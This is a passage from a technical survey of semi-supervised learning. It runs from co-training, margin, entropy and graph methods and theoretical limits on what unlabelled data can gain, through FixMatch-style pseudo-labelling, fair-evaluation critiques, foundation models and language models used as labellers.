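Independence lets a classifier learn from unreliable labels. If 30% of faculty pages and 2% of other pages have a link reading "my advisor", a rule that labels every page with such a link "faculty" and every other page "not faculty" will get many labels wrong. But whatever a page's text, its chance of being labelled "faculty" is 30% if it is a faculty page and 2% if it isn't. The errors are therefore random with respect to the text, and a classifier with enough pages can tell the two kinds of text apart. Blum and Mitchell proved that an initial classifier only slightly better than chance is enough, provided the rule for the other view can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples. Balcan and Blum's *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* reduced the requirement to a single labelled example for linear rules, which divide the inputs with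 a straight line or flat surface.

Co-training fails if the two views are identical, because every classifier agrees with itself, so the unlabelled pages can't eliminate any. It can also fail when the views share a cause other than the class. If only one department's students use "my advisor" as link text, faculty pages elsewhere don't receive such links, and the text classifier learns to recognise that department's faculty rather than faculty in general.

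Blum and Mitchell thought independence somewhat plausible, since different people write the page and the link. They also pointed out that, if it held, only four pairs of rules would always agree given unlimited unlabelled pages: the correct pair, the same pair with the classes swapped, and the two pairs that put every page in one class. Labels would then be needed for little more than naming the classes, as in Castelli and Cover's mixtures.

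### Boundaries in sparse regions

A support vector machine places a linear boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The transductive version, which Thorsten Joachims applied to text in 1999, also keeps the boundary away from unlabelled examples. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score of an input, with a positive score for one class (y = 1) and a negative score for the other (y = −1). The method minimises

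½‖w‖² + C Σ over labelled of max(0, 1 − y f(x)) + C* Σ over unlabelled of max(0, 1 − |f(x)|)

The first term favours a wide margin. The second penalises labelled examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The third penalises unlabelled examples close to the boundary on either side. C and C* set the relative weights.

Suppose there is a labelled A at 0, a labelled B at 10, and unlabelled points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The labelled points alone put the boundary at 5. If the margin must also be free of unlabelled points, the boundary moves to 7.5, the middle of the widest gap. Each gap can be a local minimum, so the search may stop at the wrong one. Implementations usually also fix the share of unlabelled examples in each class, because otherwise the method might clear the margin by putting nearly all of them on one side.

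Entropy minimisation, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004, applies the same idea to classifiers that output probabilities. The entropy H = −Σ p_k log p_k measures how undecided a prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1. Training minimises

−Σ over labelled of log p(y | x) + λ Σ over unlabelled of H(x)

Predictions are least certain near the boundary, so the second term favours boundaries with few unlabelled examples nearby. But it favours confident predictions whether or not they are right.

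Both methods assume that the best boundary runs through a sparse region. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives three examples in which this is false, even though each class has a distribution with a single peak.

In the first example, two equally common normal classes have centres at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 1, where the error is 15.9%, but the combined density of the two classes has its single peak there. Moving the boundary to a sparser region would push it into one of the tails and put nearly every input in the same class.

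In the second example, the inputs do form two visible clumps. Class A is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B is centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are again equally common.

| Boundary | Position | A's misclassified | B's misclassified | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the class densities cross | 1.66 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Where the inputs are sparsest | 2.36 | 0.9% | 20.6% | 10.7% |

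The errors printed in the paper are about twice as large, apparently because they are the sum of the two classes' error rates rather than the average. At 1.66, class A's density is falling faster than class B's is rising, so the total density keeps falling until 2.36.

The third example makes this effect as large as possible. Where the classes overlap, A's density falls to zero along a straight line, while B's rises from zero almost as steeply. The total density therefore falls slightly across the overlap and is lowest at the far end, where A's density reaches zero. A boundary there misclassifies every B in the overlap. The best boundary is near the middle and makes half as many errors.

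In all three cases, a learner that ignores the unlabelled data and minimises mistakes on the labelled examples will approach the best boundary as it gets more labels.

Philippe Rigollet had stated the cluster assumption precisely in 2007. Once very thin connections are removed, the inputs whose density p(x) exceeds a chosen level a form one or more connected regions, and the assumption is that the most probable class is the same throughout each region. It does not cover inputs below the level. In the second example this assumption is narrowly false, because any level low enough to include part of B's clump also extends A's clump past 1.66, where class B is more likely.

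Ben-David and colleagues argue that in the worst case, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most about d, the number of features, even where Rigollet's assumption holds.

### Passing labels along a graph

Graph methods represent each input as a node and join similar inputs with edges. The weight w_ij of an edge is larger when inputs i and j are more similar, and the assumption is that nodes joined by a heavy edge usually share a class. In a 2003 form of label propagation by Xiaojin Zhu and colleagues, each node has a value between 0 and 1. Labelled nodes stay fixed at 1 for class A or 0 for class B, and the other values minimise

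Σ over edges of w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

Setting the derivative with respect to f_i to zero gives

f_i = Σ over j of w_ij f_j / Σ over j of w_ij

so each unlabelled node has the weighted average of its neighbours' values. One can find the solution by repeatedly replacing every unlabelled value with that average.

Take a chain of five nodes with equal edge weights, and fix the ends at 1 and 0. The three equations are f₂ = (1 + f₃)/2, f₃ = (f₂ + f₄)/2 and f₄ = f₃/2. Substituting the first and third into the second gives f₃ = 1/4 + f₃/2, so f₃ = 0.5, and then f₂ = 0.75 and f₄ = 0.25. Repeated averaging from zero approaches the same values:

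| Round | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

The second node goes to class A and the fourth to class B, while the middle node is undecided. If the edge between the third and fourth nodes has a weight of only 0.2, the values become 0.875, 0.75 and 0.125, and the class boundary falls on that edge. Anyone who can add nodes or edges can therefore move the boundary.

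Another graph method, minimum cut, assigns each node a value of 0 or 1 and minimises the total weight of edges between nodes of different classes. On the chain with equal weights, cutting any of the four edges gives the same total, so the solution isn't unique. Balcan and Blum describe a more serious failure.

In their example, the nodes form two groups, one for each class. Every node is joined to all the others in its group, and a small share of the possible edges between the groups are also present. Suppose each group has 500 nodes, two of them labelled, and 5,000 edges run between the groups. Separating the groups correctly cuts all 5,000 of those edges, but separating just the two labelled A's from everything else cuts only about 1,000. The minimum cut therefore isolates those two nodes and misclassifies the other 498 A's.

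Label propagation does slightly better here. If the edges between the groups are spread evenly, the unlabelled values are about 0.55 in one group and 0.45 in the other. With three labels in the first group and one in the second, the values rise to about 0.77 and 0.70, so a cutoff at 0.5 puts both groups in class A.

### Compatibility

Balcan and Blum showed that all these assumptions fit one framework. The learner starts with a family of possible rules and a compatibility measure, χ(f, x), which scores from 0 to 1 how well rule f suits input x. A rule's "unlabeled error rate" is the average of 1 − χ over the inputs. For a margin method, this can be the share of inputs within a chosen distance of the boundary. For co-training, it is the share on which the two views disagree, and for a graph, the share of edges that the rule cuts. None of these requires labels, so the learner can use unlabelled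 examples to discard incompatible rules and labelled ones to choose among the rest.

Suppose the family C is finite and contains a rule that is both correct and fully compatible. To reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(1/ε) [ln |C| + ln(2/δ)] unlabelled examples

(1/ε) [ln |C(ε)| + ln(2/δ)] labelled examples

where C(ε) contains the rules whose unlabelled error rate is at most ε. With a million rules, of which ten are in C(ε), and with ε and δ both 0.05, this comes to 351 unlabelled and 120 labelled examples. The standard bound for labelled examples alone is 337.

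The gain depends on the distribution as well as on the assumption. If inputs are spread evenly throughout a ball, assuming that the correct rule doesn't cut through clusters excludes no rules. If the correct rule is incompatible with the assumption, the learner may discard it. Ben-David and colleagues object that the framework offers no way to verify the assumption, and that if it is wrong, a learner restricted to compatible rules may have a high error however many labels it gets. Balcan and Blum respond by ranking the rules by compatibility instead of discarding any, and alternating between this ranking and one chosen without unlabelled data. The learner then needs only slightly more labels when the assumption is wrong than it would have needed without the assumption.

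They also identify a problem with adding the two kinds of error, as many practical methods do. Suppose one rule has an unlabelled error rate of 0 and is wrong half the time. A second has an unlabelled error rate of 0.5 and is wrong 10% of the time. All the others have an unlabelled error rate of 0.6, and one of them happens to fit the few labelled examples perfectly, although it is no better than guessing. The second rule is the best choice. A learner that minimises labelled error plus λ times unlabelled error will choose it over the first only if λ is at most 0.8, and over the rule that fits the labelled examples perfectly only if λ is at least 1, so no value of λ makes the learner choose the second rule over both.

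### Knowing the inputs without an assumption

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how far unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels a learner needs if nothing links p(x) to the classes. They assumed the learner knows p(x) exactly, which is the most that unlabelled data could reveal.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with every A to the left of some boundary and every B to the right. The labelled examples show only that the boundary is somewhere between the last A and the first B. A learner that puts it at the last A may misclassify everything in that gap, and needs at most

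ln(1/δ) / ε

labels. A learner that knows p(x) can put the boundary where half of the gap's probability lies on each side. This halves the largest possible error, so it needs at most

[ln(1/δ) + ln 2] / (2ε)

For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, these bounds are 300 and 185 labels. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if the distribution of inputs is smooth and ε and δ are small, no method can reduce the first figure by much more than half.

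The shape of that distribution makes no difference. The proof replaces each input x with F(x), the share of inputs at or below x. This stretches and compresses the line until the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a single boundary remains a single boundary. Two well-separated clumps are no more useful than an even spread, because the proof allows the boundary to run through the middle of a clump.

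If even the best boundary makes mistakes, the number of labels needed is of order ln(1/δ)/ε², whether or not p(x) is known. For rules that assign up to d separate intervals to one class, it is of order [2d + ln(1/δ)]/ε², again in both cases. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that knowing p(x) never reduces the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, which depends only on the family of rules.

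### Gaps that labelled examples miss

Other researchers had reached similarly pessimistic conclusions even when they made a cluster assumption. Rigollet found that, for a fixed collection of distributions, unlabelled data did not make the error fall faster as labels accumulated. In *Unlabeled data*, Singh, Nowak and Zhu explained why and found cases where unlabelled data do help.

When clusters have sharp edges and are separated by a gap of width γ, unlabelled data help if the gap is narrower than the typical distance between neighbouring labelled examples but wider than that between neighbouring unlabelled examples. With d features, these distances are about n^(−1/d) for n labelled examples and m^(−1/d) for m unlabelled ones.

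If inputs with two features fill a square with sides of length 1, then 100 labelled examples are about 0.1 apart and a million unlabelled ones about 0.001 apart. A gap of 0.02 is too small to detect from the labelled examples, but it can be detected from the unlabelled ones. The labelled examples alone are enough to detect a gap of 0.3, and neither set is enough to detect one of 0.0001. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. Rigollet's result is consistent with this, because any fixed gap can be detected from the labelled examples once there are enough of them.

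The main application is regression, where the quantity to be predicted varies smoothly within each cluster but may jump between clusters. With two features and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, two derivatives), the squared error falls as n^(−2/3) if the learner can find the clusters, where n is the number of labelled examples. Without unlabelled data, no learner can guarantee better than about n^(−1/2) when the gap between clusters is narrow. The faster rate requires far more than n^(2d) unlabelled examples, where d is the number of features. With 100 labels and two features, n^(2d) is 100 million.

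When clusters overlap, unlabelled data continue to improve the convergence rate however many labels there are. The density of inputs changes abruptly where an overlap begins. Unlabelled examples can locate that edge precisely, whereas a learner with only labelled examples averages across it. Singh and colleagues later corrected some definitions and technical conditions without changing the main results.

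All of this is consistent with the limit of a factor of two, because Singh and colleagues assume that the predicted quantity changes abruptly only at the edges of clusters, while Ben-David and colleagues allow the boundary to be anywhere.

### When a constant factor becomes unlimited

In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013), Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi tested Ben-David and colleagues' conjecture for problems where some rule in the family is always right. For a finite family C that includes the rules "always A" and "always B", they found that knowing p(x) reduces the number of labelled examples needed by at most a factor of order ln |C|. Their comparison allows the learner without this knowledge twice the error.

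They proved a similar limit for infinite families with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign the two classes in every possible combination, and it is 1 for a single boundary on a line. For these families, the factor is on the order of the VC dimension times log(1/ε). Mey and Loog report a 2019 result by Alexander Golovnev and colleagues that some families have a gap proportional to the VC dimension, so a "constant" factor can be very large.

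For families with an infinite VC dimension, the conjecture fails completely. In Darnstädt and colleagues' example, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the class is the digit at one unknown position. Some positions contain a 1 half the time and others much less often, but the learner doesn't know which are which. It can use unlabelled strings to find the positions that are almost always 0, then discard the rules for those positions, because always predicting 0 is nearly as accurate. For an error of 20%, this leaves about a thousand positions, however long the strings are, and a limited number of labels is enough to choose between them.

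Without unlabelled strings, no fixed number of labels is enough for every string length. In long enough strings, many positions will match all the labels by chance, and the learner can't tell which one is right. An adversary can choose the string length and the order of the positions so that the learner's predictions are hardly better than guesses.

In Partha Niyogi's example from the same year, which Mey and Loog describe, the inputs lie on a closed curve in the plane, with one class on each half. If the curve is known, the learner only has to find the two points where the class changes. Otherwise, the curve could bend in so many ways that no finite set of labelled points can determine the classes of the inputs between them.

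### How many unlabelled examples are enough?

These unlimited gains depend on an unlimited supply of unlabelled data. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, set a stricter test. They keep the set of possible problems fixed and let the number of unlabelled examples, u(ℓ), depend only on the number of labels, ℓ. Unlabelled data help if, in the worst case over these problems, the ratio of the excess error (the error above the best possible) with them to the excess error without them tends to zero as ℓ grows.

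Under these rules, unlabelled data cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable. If ℓ labelled and u(ℓ) unlabelled examples are enough to reach some error, then so are ℓ + u(ℓ) labelled ones, because the learner can ignore the extra labels. This argument does not apply to Darnstädt and colleagues' example, where the number of unlabelled examples needed grows with the length of the strings and has no limit that depends on ℓ alone. It also does not apply to Niyogi's learner, which knows the curve exactly, or to Singh and colleagues' case of a narrow gap, where the set of problems changes with the sample sizes so that the gap is always visible in the unlabelled sample but not in the labelled one.

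Göpfert and colleagues then constructed a problem that passes the test. There are only two possible inputs. The more common one makes up a share p of all inputs and belongs to class A with probability p, while the other belongs to class A with probability 1 − p. The learner therefore only has to find out which input is more common. If p is 0.51, this is hard, but getting it wrong raises the error only from 49% to 51%. With ℓ labelled examples alone, the best achievable expected excess error is of order 1/√ℓ. Adding ℓ² unlabelled examples reduces it to order 1/ℓ.

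The result depends on a wrong choice adding little error when p is close to one half. In another version, the more common input still usually belongs to class A, but the strength of that tendency doesn't depend on p. A wrong choice can then add a lot of error even when the two inputs are almost equally common. For any number of unlabelled examples fixed in advance, p can be so close to one half that the examples don't show which input is more common, and the worst-case rate doesn't improve.

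The successful example needs no labels, since the frequencies alone determine the best rule. Göpfert and colleagues therefore combined it with an ordinary problem in which unlabelled data don't improve the rate. In the combined problem, unlabelled examples improve the rate from 1/√ℓ to 1/ℓ, but no further, however many are used.

They also proved that, when the error falls as a power of ℓ, the rate improves only if u(ℓ) grows faster than linearly in ℓ. A fixed ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples, even a thousand to one, can at most reduce the error by a constant factor. *Semi-Supervised Learning*, a 2020 paper on cases where unlabelled data is "equally useful", fits this pattern. In the models it covers, the error falls as 1/n when the number of unlabelled examples grows in proportion to the number of labels n, which is no faster than with labels alone. If the number of unlabelled examples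 grows as n², the error falls as 1/n².

A constant-factor reduction can still matter a lot to someone paying for labels. A hospital that needs 185 diagnoses instead of 300 saves more than a third of its specialist's labelling time, although under Göpfert and colleagues' definition the unlabelled scans have not helped.

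## Neural networks that label their own data, 2013 to 2026

Researchers who trained neural networks on photographs studied how unlabelled data helps in typical cases, where classes often form separate groups, rather than what it can guarantee in the worst case, as Göpfert, Ben-David and their colleagues did. In 2013, networks needed thousands of labels to sort small photographs into ten classes with an error near 10%. By 2020, networks that train on their own guesses needed about 40 labels to do the same.

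### Guessing a label and training on it

In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee used a neural network to predict the class of each unlabelled image, then trained the network as if the prediction, called a pseudo-label, were correct. McLachlan had done much the same with normal distributions in the 1970s. Both methods resemble EM with hard assignments, which puts each unlabelled example entirely in its most likely class. However, Lee's network computes p(y|x) without modelling p(x). It gives each image one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities.

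Without a model of p(x), ordinary EM would change nothing. Suppose the network gives an unlabelled image an 80% probability of being a cat and 20% of being a dog. The E-step would count it as 0.8 of a cat and 0.2 of a dog, and the M-step would maximise

0.8 log p(cat | x) + 0.2 log p(dog | x)

Suppose a network gives an unlabelled image a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for the only other class. If those probabilities are also the training targets, training doesn't change them, because by Jensen's inequality they already maximise the expected log-likelihood. A hard guess sets the targets to 1 and 0 instead, so training pushes the probability of "cat" above 0.8.

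Hard guesses therefore make the network more confident, much as entropy minimisation does, and they rely on the same cluster assumption.

A network of this kind has no model of p(x), so it can't be harmed by a false one, the way the classifiers in Cozman and colleagues' examples were. But it has no likelihood to measure how well it fits the unlabelled images, and it must assign every image to one of the known classes, including images that belong to none of them.

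### The same answer for altered copies

Consistency training uses a different kind of knowledge. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone mirrors it or shifts it a few pixels, so the network should give both versions the same answer. In the simplest method, the Π-model, the network receives two randomly altered copies u′ and u″ of each unlabelled image, and training adds the penalty

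Σ over unlabelled images of ‖p(y | u′) − p(y | u″)‖²

If the network gives one copy of an image 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", and gives the other copy 60% and 40%, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A network that gave every image the same answer would have no penalty, and only the labelled examples prevent this.

The method relies on the smoothness assumption, but a person decides which inputs count as close. That choice supplies information about p(y|x) that the unlabelled images lack. It also depends on the task, since mirroring an image preserves the label if it shows a cat but not if it shows a 2.

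Two refinements followed in 2017. In the Π-model, the target for each copy comes from a network that changes at every step. Mean Teacher takes the target from a second network, whose parameters are a running average of the first one's. If each update keeps 99% of the old average, the average covers roughly the last hundred steps, so a single bad step has little effect. Virtual adversarial training searches for the tiny change to the image that would affect the output most, instead of altering the image at random, and trains the network to keep its output stable under that change.

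By 2019 the methods had become more elaborate. MixMatch averages the network's predictions for several altered copies of an unlabelled image, then sharpens the average by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. Squaring, for instance, turns 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. MixMatch also trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. UDA (unsupervised data augmentation) predicts the class from the original or a lightly altered copy, then uses that prediction as the label when training on a heavily distorted copy.

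### One image through FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, kept two of these ingredients, pseudo-labels and strong distortion, and dropped most of the rest. Let α(x) be a weakly altered copy of an image, shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height and sometimes mirrored. Let A(x) be a strongly altered copy, with random distortions and a blanked-out square. Each training step uses B labelled images and μB unlabelled ones. The labelled part of the loss is

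ℓ_s = (1/B) Σ over labelled (x, y) of −log p(y | α(x))

For an unlabelled image u, let q be the largest class probability for α(u), and let c be the class that has it. The unlabelled part is

ℓ_u = (1/μB) Σ over unlabelled u of 1[q ≥ τ] × (−log p(c | A(u)))

where 1[q ≥ τ] equals 1 if q reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Training minimises ℓ_s + λ ℓ_u. In most of their experiments, Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95, λ to 1, B to 64 and μ to 7, so each step used 448 unlabelled images.

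For example, given a weakly altered copy of an unlabelled cat photograph, the network assigns a probability of 96% to "cat", 3% to "dog" and 1% to the other eight classes combined. Since 96% is above the threshold, "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. Given a strongly altered copy of the same photograph, the network assigns only 40% to "cat", 45% to "dog" and 15% to the rest. The loss for this image is −log 0.40 = 0.92.

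The gradient for each score is the network's probability minus the target, or 0.40 − 1 = −0.60 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". Training therefore raises the cat score and lowers the others. If the scores moved by these amounts, the probability of "cat" for the distorted copy would rise from 40% to 63%, but a real step is much smaller. If the weakly altered copy had received 90% for "cat", the image would have contributed nothing to the gradient.

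The sum is divided by 448, the number of unlabelled images in the batch, including those below the threshold. Few images pass early in training, so the unlabelled part of the loss starts small and grows as the network becomes more confident. Earlier methods needed a schedule to increase it gradually. The averaging also stops the unlabelled images from outweighing the labelled ones, as they did in Nigam's web-page experiment. If λ is 1 and there are 40 labelled images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, each labelled image has as much weight over training as 1,250 unlabelled images that pass.

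FixMatch's hard pseudo-labels rely on the cluster assumption, and its use of strongly altered copies relies on the distortions leaving the class unchanged. Its threshold relies on the network's confident guesses being mostly right, an assumption about the network rather than the data.

A common way to alter text is to translate it into another language and back. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* reports better results, by as much as 10% on one data set, when a language model makes the alterations instead.

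### How early mistakes spread

Suppose the network had instead given the weakly altered cat 96% for "dog". The step would have been just as strong, but towards the wrong class. Similar cats would then have been more likely to pass the threshold as dogs and push the network further in the same direction. This is called confirmation bias. The true labels may do little to stop it, because a large network can fit both the 40 correct labels and thousands of wrong ones.

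In Sohn and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, accuracy depended on how the images were altered and on the threshold for accepting pseudo-labels. When they trained on weakly instead of strongly altered copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. When they used strongly altered copies to produce the pseudo-labels, training broke down early. Lowering the threshold admitted more pseudo-labels but made them less accurate, and a low threshold reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points.

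The choice of labelled examples matters too, as it did for EM's starting point. With one label per class, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. When Sohn and colleagues chose the most typical image of each class, the median accuracy was 78%, and when they chose outliers it was 10%. Nobody could select images this way in practice, because it relied on networks trained on all the labels.

### What fair comparisons did to the gains

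Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) suspected that published comparisons made semi-supervised methods look better than they were. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, they reimplemented five methods using the same network. They then compared these with a baseline trained only on labelled data, running 1,000 trials for each to find good settings.

The gains were smaller in Oliver and colleagues' test. Samuli Laine and Timo Aila had reported that, with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the Π-model cut the error from 34.9% to 12.4%, but in this test it cut the error from 20.3% to 16.4%. Mean Teacher's gain fell from about 8 points to about 4. The best combination, virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation, reached an error of 13.1%. A larger, carefully tuned network reached 13.4% without any unlabelled images, and the standard network reached 12.1% when it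 was first trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. The advantage of training on ImageNet first depends on the labelled collection being related to the task, and it disappeared when the task was to read house numbers.

In another test, the network had to tell six kinds of animal apart, with 400 labels for each, while the unlabelled images came from four classes, some of which weren't among the six. When the overlap was small, adding unlabelled images could make the error higher than using none. Oliver and colleagues did not readjust the settings for this test, so better tuning might have reduced the harm. This kind of mismatch is common. For example, someone building a system to recognise ten people might add a large set of strangers' faces.

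Tuning also requires labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 labelled test examples. Methods often differed by less than one point. In tests on house numbers, researchers had commonly trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000 more. Anyone who was really short of labels would have used those 7,000 for training.

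Sohn and colleagues followed part of this advice by running FixMatch and its competitors in the same code with the same network. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over five choices of labelled images:

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | | 54.26% | 14.01% |
| Pseudo-labels | | 49.78% | 16.09% |
| Mean Teacher | | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| MixMatch | 47.54% | 11.05% | 6.42% |
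| UDA | 29.05% | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| ReMixMatch | 19.10% | 5.44% | 4.72% |
| FixMatch, RandAugment distortions | 13.81% | 5.07% | 4.26% |
| FixMatch, CTAugment distortions | 11.39% | 5.07% | 4.31% |

ReMixMatch is a successor to MixMatch that uses strong distortions. RandAugment and CTAugment are two ways of choosing distortions at random. With 250 labels, plain pseudo-labels are wrong half the time, and FixMatch makes about a tenth as many mistakes. The 40-label results are less certain because the error depended heavily on which 40 images were labelled.

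With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ReMixMatch did better than FixMatch. Sohn and colleagues then added a rule to FixMatch that pushes the proportions of its predicted classes towards those in the labelled set. This lowered its error to 40.1%, against 44.3% for ReMixMatch. The rule works only if the unlabelled set has the same proportions as the labelled set.

### Starting from a pretrained network

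These networks started from random parameters, but most image classifiers now start from a network already trained on millions of pictures, and CIFAR-10 has become too easy to test them. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) therefore chose six harder data sets. The tasks were to recognise textures, scenes, satellite images and eye disease, to count objects in synthetic pictures, and to judge depth in driving scenes. They used CLIP, which was pretrained on pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which was pretrained on pictures alone. They tried two label counts for each data set, ranging from 1 to 80 labels per class across the six. To avoid tuning on labels that a real user wouldn't have, they chose settings using seven measures that need only unlabelled images.

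When they adjusted all the parameters, training on the labels alone matched or beat four semi-supervised methods. They then tried LoRA and AdaptFormer, two ways of adapting a network by training only a small number of parameters. These are the average accuracies over the 12 combinations of data set and label count:

| Training | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
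|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 53.9% | 48.6% | 47.8% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| FineSSL | 53.9% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 46.8% |
| Self-training, one model | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Self-training, two adaptations pooled | 59.3% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| Self-training, both networks pooled | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

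FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold, SoftMatch gives doubtful pseudo-labels a lower weight instead of discarding them, and FineSSL was designed for pretrained networks. With DINOv2, all four methods did worse on average than training on the labelled data alone, though SoftMatch did better than that baseline with CLIP.

Results differed widely between the tasks being averaged. With DINOv2, LoRA and two labels per class, SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite images from 63% to 80%, and FineSSL raised it to 87%. On driving scenes with ten labels per class, SoftMatch lowered accuracy from 72% to 28%. One possible reason is that the four driving classes divide up depth, which varies continuously, so the pictures may not form the separate groups that the cluster assumption requires. In a separate test on textures, eye disease and driving scenes, Zhang and colleagues first trained on the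 labels and then ran SoftMatch, and accuracy still fell on all three.

In one method, each adapted network votes for one class. If three of four networks label an image "forest" and the fourth labels it "park", the pseudo-label is 75% forest and 25% park. A fresh copy of one pretrained network then trains on every pseudo-label, with no confidence threshold. Voting gives each network equal influence, whereas averaging their probabilities would favour the most confident one. Pooling helps because different networks make partly different mistakes, and co-training gained a similar advantage from two views of a web page. Pooling two pretrained networks raised average accuracy 5 to 10 points above training on labels alone. Some of that gain comes from combining the two networks, an advantage that neither has when trained on labels alone.

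Later results are more favourable to unlabelled data. In robot control, *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) reports that unlabelled data improved every parameter-efficient method tested when only 10% of the recorded movements had labels. Filtering the pseudo-labels for quality gave results 2.9 points higher than using them unfiltered. In *Training a Student Expert via Semi-Supervised Foundation Model Distillation*, Taghavi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used large pretrained networks to label images for a network about an eleventh of their size. The small network outscored the large ones at outlining individual objects, even after the large ones had been adapted to the task, by 3.4 points on one data set and 1.5 on another.

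Pretraining has changed text classification too. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Balanced Deep Representation Distributions* (2026), every method built on BERT, a pretrained language network from 2018, did better than naive Bayes with EM.

### Language models as labellers

A large language model can label texts it has never seen, using what it learned from other data. This avoids the difficulty Seeger described, because the information about p(y|x) no longer has to come from the distribution of the inputs. This approach instead assumes that the model's labels are right often enough and that its mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction.

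Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, sorted tweets from ten disasters into categories such as injuries, damage and urgent needs. They compared ordinary self-training with Rahman and Caragea's two-network method, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, as the labeller. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes:

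| Labels per class | Labels only | Self-training | With GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.448 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.548 | 0.619 |
| 25 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.606 | 0.655 | 0.645 |

GPT-4o scored 0.641 by itself, which may explain why its labels stopped helping at about that level. When Ativo and colleagues ran the same two-network method with pseudo-labels from a small network trained on five labels per class, the score fell to 0.396, below the score from the labels alone. The source of the labels therefore mattered more than the training method.

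Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, found a similar contrast when they moved a BERT hate-speech classifier to a new collection of posts. They measured AUC, the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. Training BERT on its own confident labels lowered the average AUC from 0.672 to 0.647. Training it on confident labels from Llama 3, a language model from Meta, raised the average to 0.861, just below Llama's own 0.874.

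Llama's confident labels were wrong for 7% of posts in one collection, 24% in another and 35% in the third, where 99% of the errors were harmless posts marked as hateful. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if the classifier flags far too many posts. Human labels corrected some of these errors and helped BERT overtake Llama in the main tests. With 200 human labels, adding Llama's labels raised the average AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. With 2,000, the difference was only 0.008.

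Adding more machine labels doesn't always bring a large gain. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), a study of signs of depression in Bengali YouTube comments, adding 66,851 machine labels to 700 human labels raised F1 by only 0.019, to 0.794. In *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, Chung and Chen (2025) try to limit the damage from bad labels by giving the network two outputs. One learns the real task, and the other learns to predict the machine labels. The two outputs share the network's lower layers, so useful machine labels can improve the features, while wrong ones don't directly train the final classifier.

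Large models can also label their own training data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlock the Power of Unlabeled Data in Language Driving Model*, trained a model to answer questions about traffic scenes. The model answered each question about an unlabelled scene twice, the second time with hints drawn from its other answers. Training gave the most weight to the answers that changed least. With 5% of the labels, this method raised the model's score from 44.9 to 54.3, while training on all the labels gave 60.7. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), a language model writes solutions to problems without known answers, and a small verifier trained on a few solved problems selects which solutions to use for training.

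### Unlabelled images as protection

Unlabelled data can also make a classifier harder to attack. Slightly changing the pixels of an image can often make a network misclassify it, even though the image looks the same to a person. This attack targets the trained classifier rather than its training data. Training a network to resist it takes many more examples than training one to be accurate on unaltered images, but two groups showed in 2019 that most of those examples don't need labels.

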